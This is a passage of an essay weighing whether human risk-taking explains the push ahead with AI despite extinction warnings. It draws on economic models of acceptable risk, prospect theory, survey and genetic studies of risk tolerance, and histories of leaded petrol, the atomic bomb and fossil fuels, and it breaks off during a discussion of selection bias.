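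Giving the future more weight does not always favour caution either. Jones counts future generations in his second model but discounts their welfare. When he discounts it less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with a coefficient of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. This result may reflect the method more than it reflects AI. The method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree.

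Häggström's main objection is that the people put at risk have not agreed to it. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström admits that AI offers far more than five minutes, but it also endangers billions of people who, unlike the passengers, were not asked, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

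The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction they would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one product at a time. If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases is

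0.98^35 ≈ 49%

He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 said that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that more research was needed. The company released it anyway, much as the planners of the first nuclear test went ahead despite some unresolved doubts.

He asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because if every person on Earth could veto a technology, as each patient can refuse a treatment, there would be no new technologies. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom, sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström expects most people would reject Bostrom's trade if asked, though this is his guess. Whether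 people consent is a separate question from whether the gamble is a good one. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would probably help.

A further objection is that these calculations compare AI now with no AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They want humanity to have superintelligence eventually, and suggest looking for cures in the meantime through ordinary medical research and narrow AI systems. Bostrom answers that people will die during the wait, since 170,000 die every day.

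That cost is easy to compare with the risk. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that a successful launch would save everyone still alive and that the risk of extinction is now 20%. Launching today saves 80% of people on average. Waiting a year saves more if

0.992 × (1 − new risk) > 0.80

that is, if the year's work brings the risk below about 19.4%. Even on Bostrom's terms, then, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces a 20% risk by less than one percentage point. If the risk is only 1%, a year's delay would have to remove nearly all of it.

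Whether a delay would achieve that depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that puts all its computing power into safety research first and then develops AI at the original pace. The company reaches every milestone late by the same amount, but development takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total keeps growing. If the total quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can do the same development work with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In one scenario, this approach cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The figures come from forecasters' judgements, and the plan assumes that a rival won't overtake the company in the meantime.

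Jones's method also supports spending on safety. People in the United States value avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 each, more than a year's national income per person. Jones (2025) finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. A government that cites the benefits of AI but neglects cheap precautions is therefore not following the calculation that would justify going ahead.

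### What going ahead reveals

Suppose a developer hears a credible warning of a 20% chance of extinction and carries on. She may think the true figure is 2%. She may have logarithmic utility and expect AI to multiply consumption by ten, in which case she would accept a risk of up to 28%. She may be more cautious than that but expect AI to halve the death rate, which by Jones's figures could justify a 29% risk. Or she may enjoy the gamble. She carries on in every case, so carrying on is not in itself evidence that people are risk-seeking. It is not evidence of a sensible trade-off either, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that competing firms may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

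## Whether people really are risk-seeking

A decision to carry on with AI can't show whether the people who made it like danger, so the first premise needs other evidence. Researchers measure attitudes to risk in three main ways. They ask people how willing they are to take risks, count the risky things they do in daily life, such as drinking and smoking, or have them choose between gambles. Some laboratory tasks are more like games, such as one in which each pump of a simulated balloon earns money until the balloon bursts.

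Gambles are the best test of whether people are risk-seeking in the strict sense, because the experimenter sets the odds and payoffs and so knows what each gamble pays on average. Questionnaires come closer to measuring a disposition to take risks in the wide sense.

### Four kinds of gamble

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, which they based on 20 choices between gambles. Inter Press Service's *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) describes one of these choices, between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble is worth $3,200 on average, but most people take the $3,000, so they are risk-averse.

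People's preferences about risk change when the odds are long or when they stand to lose money. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. The amounts below are invented, and the two options in each row are worth the same on average.

| Kind of gamble | Sure option | Gamble | What most people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely gain | Win $950 | 95% chance of winning $1,000 | The sure gain (risk-averse) |
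| Long-shot gain | Win $50 | 5% chance of winning $1,000 | The gamble (risk-seeking) |
| Likely loss | Lose $950 | 95% chance of losing $1,000 | The gamble (risk-seeking) |
| Unlikely loss | Lose $50 | 5% chance of losing $1,000 | The sure loss (risk-averse) |

The same person may therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Prospect theory explains this mainly by the way people weigh probabilities. Most people care more about a rise from 1% to 2% than about a rise from 51% to 52%, so they give small chances too much weight and near-certainties too little. Suppose someone treats a 5% chance like a 13% chance, and a 95% chance like a 79% chance. A 5% chance of winning $1,000 then feels worth $130 instead of $50, and a 95% chance feels worth $790 instead of $950. The same weights make a 5% risk of losing $1,000 feel worse than paying $50, and a 95% risk feel better than paying $950.

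People also feel each extra dollar less as the sums grow. Losing $1,000 hurts only a little more than losing $950, so the gamble is more attractive to someone who expects to lose heavily anyway.

Kahneman and Tversky had asked between 64 and 141 students and university staff each question. Ruggeri (2020) and a large international team repeated 17 of the 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They report in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* that 94% of the results held when they combined the data from all the countries, although most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. Prospect theory could account for 91% of people's choices.

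In every country, Ruggeri and his team confirmed five of the six effects they tested. The sixth, the reversal of people's preferences when gains become losses, appeared in only 73% of their comparisons. One of these comparisons failed in most countries because people split almost evenly in both the gain and loss versions, and so had no preference to reverse. The evidence that people seek risk when they face losses is therefore less solid than the evidence for the rest of the theory.

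The team also noticed a minority who seek risk whether they stand to gain or lose. These people fit the first premise well, but the typical person seeks risk only in some situations.

### Which gamble AI resembles

In prospect theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or feel entitled to. Which of the four gambles AI resembles therefore depends on a person's reference point.

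A leader might have to choose between racing a rival and making a deal, where winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 0. The deal gives each side 50, and racing gives her an even chance of winning, so both options are worth 50 on average. If she compares everything with coming last, the deal is a sure gain of 50, and she will probably accept it. But if she already thinks of first place as hers, the same deal is a sure loss of 50, and she may race for an even chance of losing nothing.

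A leader who fears losing may therefore take risks without having a taste for risk. That fear would be much easier to change than an inborn taste for risk. It might help to present an agreement as a way for both sides to keep what they have, instead of asking each to give up the lead.

Prospect theory predicts that someone who reads that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone will be cautious, because people are usually risk-averse about unlikely losses. This holds at least until a run of harmless releases makes the danger feel smaller. People also seek risk when they have a small chance of a large gain, which is how a struggling company might see AI. One leader could see AI in several of these ways at once, and the theory doesn't predict which would most affect their decision.

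This argument also applies prospect theory far beyond the choices it was based on. Kahneman and Tversky asked about sums of money at stated odds, but nobody can state the odds of an AI catastrophe with confidence. People also survive losing $1,000, so their choices about money may be a poor guide to how they would treat a risk of death.

### How much people differ

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed attitudes to risk among about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which are home to some 90% of the world's population. It combined two measures. People rated how willing they were to take risks in general on an 11-point scale, and they made five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and an even chance of winning a fixed prize.

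Each choice determined the sure payment in the next question. Suppose the prize is $100 and the first sure payment is $50. Someone who picks the gamble next sees a higher sure payment, perhaps $75, and someone who picks the $50 sees a lower one. Five choices place each person at one of 2^5 = 32 levels of willingness to take risks.

Average willingness to take risks differs by region. The scores below are in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and 0 is the average for everyone in the survey.

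| Region | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | +0.34 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | +0.16 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | +0.15 |
| South America | −0.03 |
| South and East Asia | −0.10 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 |

These differences are small compared with those between people in the same country, which account for 91% of the variation in risk-taking. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the United States, Canada or Australia would be more willing to take risks than one from South or East Asia only about 57% of the time.

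Because 0 is the world average, the scores can't show whether humans as a whole are risk-takers. They do show that people vary widely in their willingness to take risks, and any country has plenty of both cautious and bold citizens.

It is also hard to tell which people are risk-seeking, because the measures barely agree. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each person spent a day answering questionnaires, reporting habits such as smoking and gambling, and doing laboratory tasks, most of them for real money.

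If every measure captured the same trait, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. But the average correlation between questionnaires and laboratory tasks was 0.06, which means that scores on one explained less than half a percent of the variation in the other. The average correlation among the laboratory tasks was only 0.08. When Frey and colleagues ranked people by their results on all the laboratory tasks, the rankings were almost as inconsistent as random ones.

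Questionnaires and reported habits did better. They shared a general factor, meaning a common tendency across many kinds of risk. People's scores on it were very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 among 109 people who repeated the tests six months later. This is good evidence for part of the first premise, because it suggests that some people have a lasting tendency to take risks. But the factor explained only about 19% of the variation in all the measures. Much of the rest was specific to one area of life, such as health, investment or sport, or to a single test.

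The laboratory payments may have been too small for people to take seriously. A laboratory task may also measure how people respond to its specific rules. A person who describes herself as daring is probably thinking of her everyday life rather than a task like inflating a simulated balloon. Whatever the reason, a researcher could call the same person cautious or bold depending on the test.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between questionnaires, but only about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. The unreliability of individual measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed, so noise isn't the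 main reason for the weak correlations. Bagaïni and colleagues question whether the measures capture the same thing.

This makes other kinds of risk-taking an unreliable guide to how people will respond to risks from AI. Even if most people enjoyed dangerous sports, they might not accept a dangerous technology.

### Genes and migration

Another claim in the argument is that people take risks "by nature". The best-known evidence for this concerns DRD4, a gene that helps control dopamine, a brain chemical important in learning and reward. About 20% of people carry a variant called 7R, in which one stretch of the gene repeats seven times. National Geographic reports that dozens of studies have linked 7R to risk-taking and a taste for new experiences. For example, *Genetic Determinants of Financial Risk Taking* (Kuhnen and Chiao, 2009) found that carriers took 25% more risk with investments than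 other people.

Chuansheng Chen and colleagues connected the gene to migration in *Population Migration and the Variation of Dopamine D4 Receptor (DRD4) Allele Frequencies* (1999). They compiled data on 2,320 people from 39 populations and compared how far each population had migrated in prehistoric times with how common the long versions of the gene were. The correlation was 0.85, which is very high. This seems to suggest that people with the long versions were more restless and spread them around the world as they migrated.

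But chance can produce such a pattern. When a small group leaves home, its descendants inherit whatever genes the founders happened to carry, and each new departure repeats the process. Neighbouring populations also share ancestors and intermarry, so the 39 populations are not independent evidence. Matthews and Butler corrected for this in *Novelty-seeking DRD4 polymorphisms are associated with human migration distance out-of-Africa* (2011) and still found a link between migration distance and two variants, 7R and the shorter 2R, that chance and mixing alone could not explain.

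Even a real link would not show that the variant made people leave. Among the Ariaal, an African people, carriers of 7R tend to be better fed than non-carriers if they are nomads, but worse fed if they live in settled villages. The variant might therefore have become more common because it helped people who were already on the move.

Kenneth Kidd, a Yale geneticist who helped to discover 7R, doubts that it is an explorer's gene. He thinks many of the studies that link it to exploration have "mushy methods or math", and he points out that a similar number of studies contradict them. In his view, many genes are involved, some of them by making people able to explore rather than by making them want to. Discover's *How the "fierce people" came to be* warns that research of this kind tends to produce striking results that later turn out to be false positives.

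The largest genetic study so far supports those who doubt earlier claims linking particular genes to risk-taking. Earlier researchers had mostly tested suspected genes in small samples. *Genome-wide association analyses of risk tolerance and risky behaviors* (Karlsson Linnér, Biroli et al., 2019) instead searched the whole genome in a combined sample of over a million people, with strict thresholds to exclude flukes. It found 99 regions linked to general risk tolerance, but no evidence that the previously suspected genes played a special part.

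In an earlier manuscript of the study, Beauchamp and the same team examined the 15 most commonly tested genes connected with dopamine and serotonin, another chemical messenger, and found no evidence of more than a negligible effect. Their data covered most, though not necessarily all, of the variants used in earlier studies. Everyone in the sample had European ancestry, so the study can't settle what happened during migrations elsewhere.

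Twin studies suggest that about 30% of the differences in risk tolerance between people are genetic. But the genetic effects are spread over so many places in the genome that each one is tiny. When Beauchamp and his co-authors combined them into a single score, the score explained at most 1.6% of the variation in how people described their own willingness to take risks.

None of these figures measures how daring humans are as a species. Twin studies and genome searches look at why people differ from one another, so they would not detect a trait that everybody shares equally. For example, genes are the reason almost all humans are born with two legs, but they explain very little of why a few people have only one. Pääbo's contrast between modern humans and Neanderthals is closer to the right kind of evidence, but it compares how far each group spread, and boats or larger populations could explain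 that as well as temperament.

### Pioneers in Quebec

If genes for restlessness exist, the settlement of new land could have spread them. In the 1830s, loggers and young farming families began moving up the Saguenay valley in Quebec. The geneticist Laurent Excoffier and colleagues analysed centuries of parish records and found that couples at the front of the settlement married earlier and had more children (9.1 per family, against 7.9) than couples who stayed behind. The pioneers' children also tended to marry early, so each pioneer couple had about 20% more descendants.

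Such an advantage adds up quickly. If pioneers start as 10% of a population and leave 1.2 times as many descendants in every generation, their share after ten generations is

(0.1 × 1.2^10) ÷ (0.1 × 1.2^10 + 0.9) ≈ 41%

This assumes that the advantage lasts and that the two groups don't mix, neither of which is likely over such a long time. Excoffier thinks this process, sometimes called gene surfing, may have favoured curiosity and risk-taking as humans spread around the world.

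However, the process works for any gene that pioneers carry, including one for curly hair. The Quebec families also had easy access to land, which would have let cautious couples marry early too. The parish records show that the frontier helped some families to multiply, but they don't record how willing anyone was to take risks.

### Why the Pacific islanders stopped

The settlement of the Pacific is a better test, because temperament and technology changed at different times. If genes for restlessness drove exploration, people should have set out again when those genes became more common, whereas if poor boats had prevented it, they should have done so when boats improved.

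The first settlers could usually see the next island before the last one had disappeared, all the way to the Solomon Islands, where they stopped for more than 30,000 years. Their boats were probably crude rafts or dugout canoes.

Most scholars of Polynesia think that seafarers whose ancestors had left Taiwan and southern China reached these islands about 3,500 years ago and mixed with the people there. Within a few centuries their descendants, the Lapita, were sailing east across the open ocean. If the 7R and 2R variants matter at all, the newcomers should have made the population a little less restless, because they carried these variants less often than the islanders did. But the newcomers had faster sailing canoes, with outriggers, that could cope with high winds and rough seas.

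The case therefore suggests that having the means to travel mattered more than temperament, although it doesn't rule temperament out. The Lapita were descended from both groups, and crossing the ocean may have required the islanders' restlessness as well as the newcomers' boats. The DRD4 variant may also have nothing to do with restlessness, as the million-person study suggests, in which case we can't infer anything about the newcomers' character from how common it was among them. But an urge to explore still doesn't easily explain the long halt.

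The boats probably changed what people wanted, too. Successful sailors gained status, and the anthropologist Wade Davis says that those who set out to find new land became legends even if they never came back. Ana Duggan, the geneticist who credits the better boat, says she isn't the sailing type, but she told National Geographic that if somebody pulled up in one of those canoes and promised to go far, "I'd get in." So a new technology can make ordinary people look like born explorers. The same may be true of AI, since few people wanted to work on it when it barely worked.

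### Founders, researchers and leaders

The argument can hold even if most people aren't bold, as long as the people making the decisions are. There is some evidence that bold people are more likely to choose to go into business. Falk and colleagues found that people who are more willing to take risks are more likely to be self-employed, and that this pattern is similar in almost all the countries surveyed. Countries whose people are more willing to take risks on average also tend to have more entrepreneurial activity, according to a Gallup article by one of the researchers behind the survey.

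But most self-employed people are very different from the head of an AI company. They include farmers, hairdressers and taxi drivers, and in poor countries many people work for themselves because they can't find a job.

The evidence about researchers is even less direct, because none of these surveys singles out AI researchers, the founders of AI companies or heads of government. Men, younger people and people who rate themselves as good at mathematics tend to be more willing to take risks. AI researchers fit that description better than the general public does, so they are probably a little more willing on average.

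Suppose nonetheless that AI founders come from the boldest 5% of people when it comes to business. On a bell curve, their average boldness in business would be about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. To estimate their boldness on some other measure, multiply this by the correlation between the two:

- At 0.41, the average between questionnaires, they would be 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, or bolder than about 80% of people.
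- At 0.1, roughly the highest average between different types of measure, they would be 0.21 above it, or bolder than about 58%.

So even if founders are strongly selected for taking risks in business, they could be fairly ordinary in other ways. Growiec and Prettner may be right that the people who decide about AI are less risk-averse than most, but being willing to risk investors' money is weak evidence that someone would risk everyone's life. The selection could also be stronger than this if people become founders because of their attitude to AI itself.

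### From one person's temperament to a society's choice

What a society does depends on both its members' wishes and how it combines them. Suppose 30% of people would accept a gamble, and 11 people picked at random decide on it independently. The table shows how likely the gamble is to go ahead under three rules, and how that changes if the share of willing people rises to 40%.

| Rule | 30% of people willing | 40% of people willing |
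|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can go ahead alone | 98% | Over 99% |
| A majority must agree | 8% | 25% |
| All must agree | About 1 in 560,000 | About 1 in 24,000 |

Changing the decision rule affects the outcome far more than making people bolder does. Under the first rule, the group almost always goes ahead even though 70% of people would refuse. Temperament matters most when a majority decides, since a modest rise in boldness then triples the chance of going ahead. Anyone who explains a society's choice by its members' love of risk therefore also has to explain why that love of risk prevails under its rules.

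People in sub-Saharan Africa score highest for risk-taking in the global survey, but the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Money, chips and trained engineers explain the location of these companies far better than willingness to take risks does.

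## Technologies adopted despite known dangers

If a love of risk makes societies ignore warnings about AI, it should also have made them ignore earlier warnings. People went ahead with leaded petrol, the atomic bomb and fossil fuels after experts had warned of serious danger. That alone doesn't show why they did it, so it helps to ask who gave the warnings and how much they knew, who gained, who bore the danger, whether there was a substitute, and how long it took for anyone to act.

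### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when the fuel in a cylinder burns too suddenly. Knocking kept carmakers from building engines that compressed the fuel more and wasted less of it. Cars at the time used only about 5% of the energy in petrol.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* reports that an industry-funded study at Harvard in the early 1920s found that lead builds up in the body. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes private warnings that scientists sent to General Motors before leaded gasoline went on sale. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether tetraethyl lead might be a serious menace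 to public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data.

Sales began in February 1923. That year Midgley calculated that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year. Irénée du Pont, whose company manufactured it, told his technical director to treat the job like a war order, because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

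In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within a week from poisoning by tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive. Some of the poisoned men had snatched at imaginary insects or become so violent that others put them in straitjackets. Thomas Midgley, who had developed the additive, held a press conference where he poured it over his hands and sniffed a bottle of it for a minute. He may have done this because he was comfortable with the risk or because he wanted to reassure customers.

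The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the arguments at a meeting the Surgeon General called in Washington on 20 May 1925. At least 11 workers had died by then, so nobody could deny that the concentrated liquid was deadly. Participants disagreed about the danger of the small amounts that would come out of exhaust pipes. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, expected lead to become by far the greatest industrial poison. Others thought there was a hazard but that nobody yet knew how big it was.

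Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial diseases, argued that a factory might control the danger of leaded gasoline but a whole country couldn't. She said that would take "eternal vigilance", and Americans didn't have the temperament for it. She too argued from human nature, but in favor of restraint. Because people would be careless with lead, she wanted the chemists to find something else.

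A naval officer who favoured leaded petrol unintentionally gave her some support. His men disliked other special fuels that smelled bad, but they spilled leaded petrol on themselves without hesitation, and he had trouble getting them to wash it off. Henderson had already observed that hydrogen sulphide, though as toxic as cyanide, seldom kills laboratory workers because the smell drives them away. Sailors who avoid a bad smell but ignore a hidden poison are misjudging the danger rather than seeking it. Other people had never heard the warning. Henderson read out a letter from a West Virginia man who had repeatedly got the fluid on his arms, up to the elbows, before he knew it was dangerous.

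Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, argued that going ahead was reasonable. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that could make a gallon of petrol go 50% further at a time when people feared that oil was running out, and he said the companies should be guided by facts, not fears. Grace Burnham, a labour representative, replied that the additive had been no gift of God to the men it killed.

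Howard's case was much stronger if lead had no substitute, and industry leaders said it had none. Kovarik shows that they knew otherwise. Oil companies were already selling petrol blended with benzene, and a government report published a week before the conference noted that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol. Midgley had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. A few months after the conference, Howard wrote privately that benzene blends prevented knock at least as well as leaded petrol. But lead was cheap, since a penny's worth treated a gallon, whereas alcohol had to make up 10% to 20% of the blend.

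Hamilton compared the companies' attitude with Britain's in the First World War. British workers coated fighter planes with a varnish containing tetrachloroethane, which damages the liver. Parliament asked questions after each death, and after 12 deaths the government switched to a substitute in 1917, although it badly needed planes. The people who demanded the change were presumably no more timid by nature than Americans, so Parliament's repeated questions seem to have made the difference.

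The American warnings did lead to a pause in sales. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, the joint venture that sold the additive, suspended sales shortly before the conference, and the delegates endorsed the suspension and asked for a publicly funded investigation. In January 1926, after about seven months, a committee of medical experts reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. But the committee had studied few people for a short time, and it warned that wider use or longer exposure might still be harmful and that the investigation must continue.

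Independent research into leaded petrol lapsed, and for the next 40 years most studies came from a laboratory that the industry funded. Its director, Robert Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director, maintained that lead was harmless below a certain level. Nearly all American petrol soon contained lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe with evidence that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Leaded petrol had left the American market by 1986 and the European one by 2000. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for road vehicles, as DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports.

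When leaded petrol was introduced, experts predicted widespread, slow poisoning and asked for a substitute, although nobody had measured the harm to children. An official of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) later said that leaded petrol had been a serious error from the beginning, but that people at the time might not have realised it.

Misjudgement explains the sailors' behaviour well, but money better explains what the companies did. They would collect the profits, while refinery workers, traffic policemen and city children breathed the lead. The law also mattered. The Surgeon General told the conference that no federal statute let him control the shipment of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had this power if petrol were a food. Americans were thus much better protected from poison in food than from poison in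 the air, although their appetite for risk was the same.

### The atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was interested. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) treats this warning as the model for later ones about new technologies. The letter was urgent and came from people with special knowledge, and the United States responded by setting out to build the atomic bomb first. Germany never mounted a sustained effort of its own. A warning can therefore be believed and acted on and still increase the danger, if its audience thinks the best defence is to develop the technology first.

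Once the work was under way, physicists also worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy from this might heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

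The physicists assessed whether the fire could spread by comparing the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in an August 1946 report. Where they were unsure, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei react very readily when they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst point.

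Reaching that point would have taken an impossibly large bomb. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across, because in a smaller one the fast particles would escape before giving up their energy. By the report's figures, this would require completely fissioning about 1.5 million kilograms of material. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, most of which did not fission.

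The three physicists ended their report by saying that further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Häggström takes this as a sign that those in charge of Trinity went ahead without knowing that it was safe. But the test took place in July 1945, 13 months before the report. Konopinski and Teller had studied the question during the war, probably in a similar way, and by the day of the test their colleagues were joking about it. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Still, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

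Compton also told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, maintained that ignition was simply impossible, so the figure may never have come from a real calculation. Taken at face value, it is a strict limit. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to

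0.000003 × 2.3 billion ≈ 6,900 deaths on average

Dario Amodei's lower estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The physicists of 1945 thus seem to have demanded far more safety than some AI developers do, although people often cite them as proof that scientists will risk anything. They also took the warning seriously enough to check it, and they were right to dismiss it, but they did not ask anyone outside their secret project.

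The scientists' warnings about what the bomb would do to the world had less success. In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly. They wrote that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and start an arms race, and that other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. They proposed first showing the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton, replied that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

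In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the United States had made public in detail. Officials held on to the petition and it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, so it failed at the first of the four steps. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, about as soon as Franck's group had feared.

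The war explains most of the decision to use the atomic bomb. American leaders wanted to end the fighting before an invasion of Japan that could have killed a great many people, and they had the bomb ready. Given that aim, they may have made a reasoned choice, though the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suffered for it.

The race with Germany, however, can't explain why the work continued after it became fairly clear, by the end of 1944, that the Germans had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project for that reason, and he is the only scientist known to have done so. He later wrote that the most common reason colleagues gave him for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the theory was right before they discussed how to use the bomb. Some also hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan. Rotblat's account is good evidence that the urge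 to explore can keep people at dangerous work after their original reason has gone, but it doesn't show that they would have begun the work, or received some $2 billion for it, without a war.

### Fossil fuels

Leaded petrol had an identifiable maker and a few officials controlled the bomb, but almost everyone benefits from fossil fuels and contributes to the danger. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius became the first scientist to calculate the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate, and he thought a warmer world would be pleasant. In 1965 scientific advisers to President Johnson warned that burning coal, oil and gas could change the climate noticeably by the end of the century.

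Oil companies also knew that their products could change the climate. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's top managers that scientists broadly agreed that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. The next year he wrote that hard decisions about energy might become critical within five to ten years. Exxon's scientists then forecast future warming quite accurately. Yet in 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said publicly that waiting 20 years to act was very unlikely to significantly affect temperatures in the middle of the next century.

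Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Even a cautious country might do little, because it bears only part of the damage from its emissions. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, spread evenly over the world's population, a country with 1% of the world's people bears $1 of it. That country loses by making any cut that costs more than $1 a tonne, although the world as a whole gains from any cut that costs less than $100. As in the experiments with shared targets, the group can fail even if nobody is daring or ignorant. The damage also comes decades after the benefit, so many of the people who will suffer most can't yet vote.

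For a long time, the substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive or had dangers of their own. The risk analyst John Graham has argued that fear of nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island left the United States deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reply that cost did more than fear to stop reactor construction. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident, American utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors. Solar power became a serious rival much later, after the price of panels had fallen more than 99% from its mid-1970s level. Much of the recent progress on emissions has come from cheaper substitutes, which people can adopt without becoming more cautious.

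The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risk that AI systems will seek power, cites climate change as evidence that warnings are not always enough. Scientists have broadly agreed about the problem for decades, but it remains unsolved, partly because emitters don't pay for the harm they cause. He thinks AI developers may similarly keep the profits from a risky system while everyone shares the danger. He acknowledges important differences, since harm from AI could be more sudden and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

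The comparison with climate change is useful but probably too gloomy, because governments have far fewer AI developers to police than users of fossil fuels. Climate warnings have also had some effect. When countries signed the Paris Agreement in 2015, forecasters expected the policies then in place to lead to well over 3°C of warming this century, and by 2025 they expected a little under 3°C. But people have decades to correct a slow start on climate change, and they may not have that long with AI.

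### Collections of ignored warnings

Large collections of cases ought to be better evidence than three examples, which anyone can pick to suit an argument. The best known collection is the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, from 2001, has 14 case studies, including asbestos and the collapse of fisheries, and the second, from 2013, adds 20, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. *Twelve late lessons*, the first volume's closing chapter, explains that the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators and others did about it. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* adds that authors had to judge people's conduct by what was known and normal at the time.

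The agency attributes these failures mainly to political and economic pressures, and little to a love of risk. The preface to the first volume, quoted in the second volume's chapter *Science for precautionary decision-making*, says that a lack of political will, in the face of conflicting costs and benefits, seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter, blames opposition from businesses that expect short-term losses, and scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that something is harmful. A co-author of the chapter on business writes on the website FFUE that economic motives often drive decisions to ignore a warning, along with regulatory, cultural and psychological influences.

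However, these volumes can't show how often societies ignore warnings, because the editors chose cases in which a warning was right and people acted late or not at all. Such a selection can be misleading. Suppose experts issue 200 warnings, of which 50 are right.

| | People act | People do not act |
|---|---|---|
| The warning is right | 30 | 20 |
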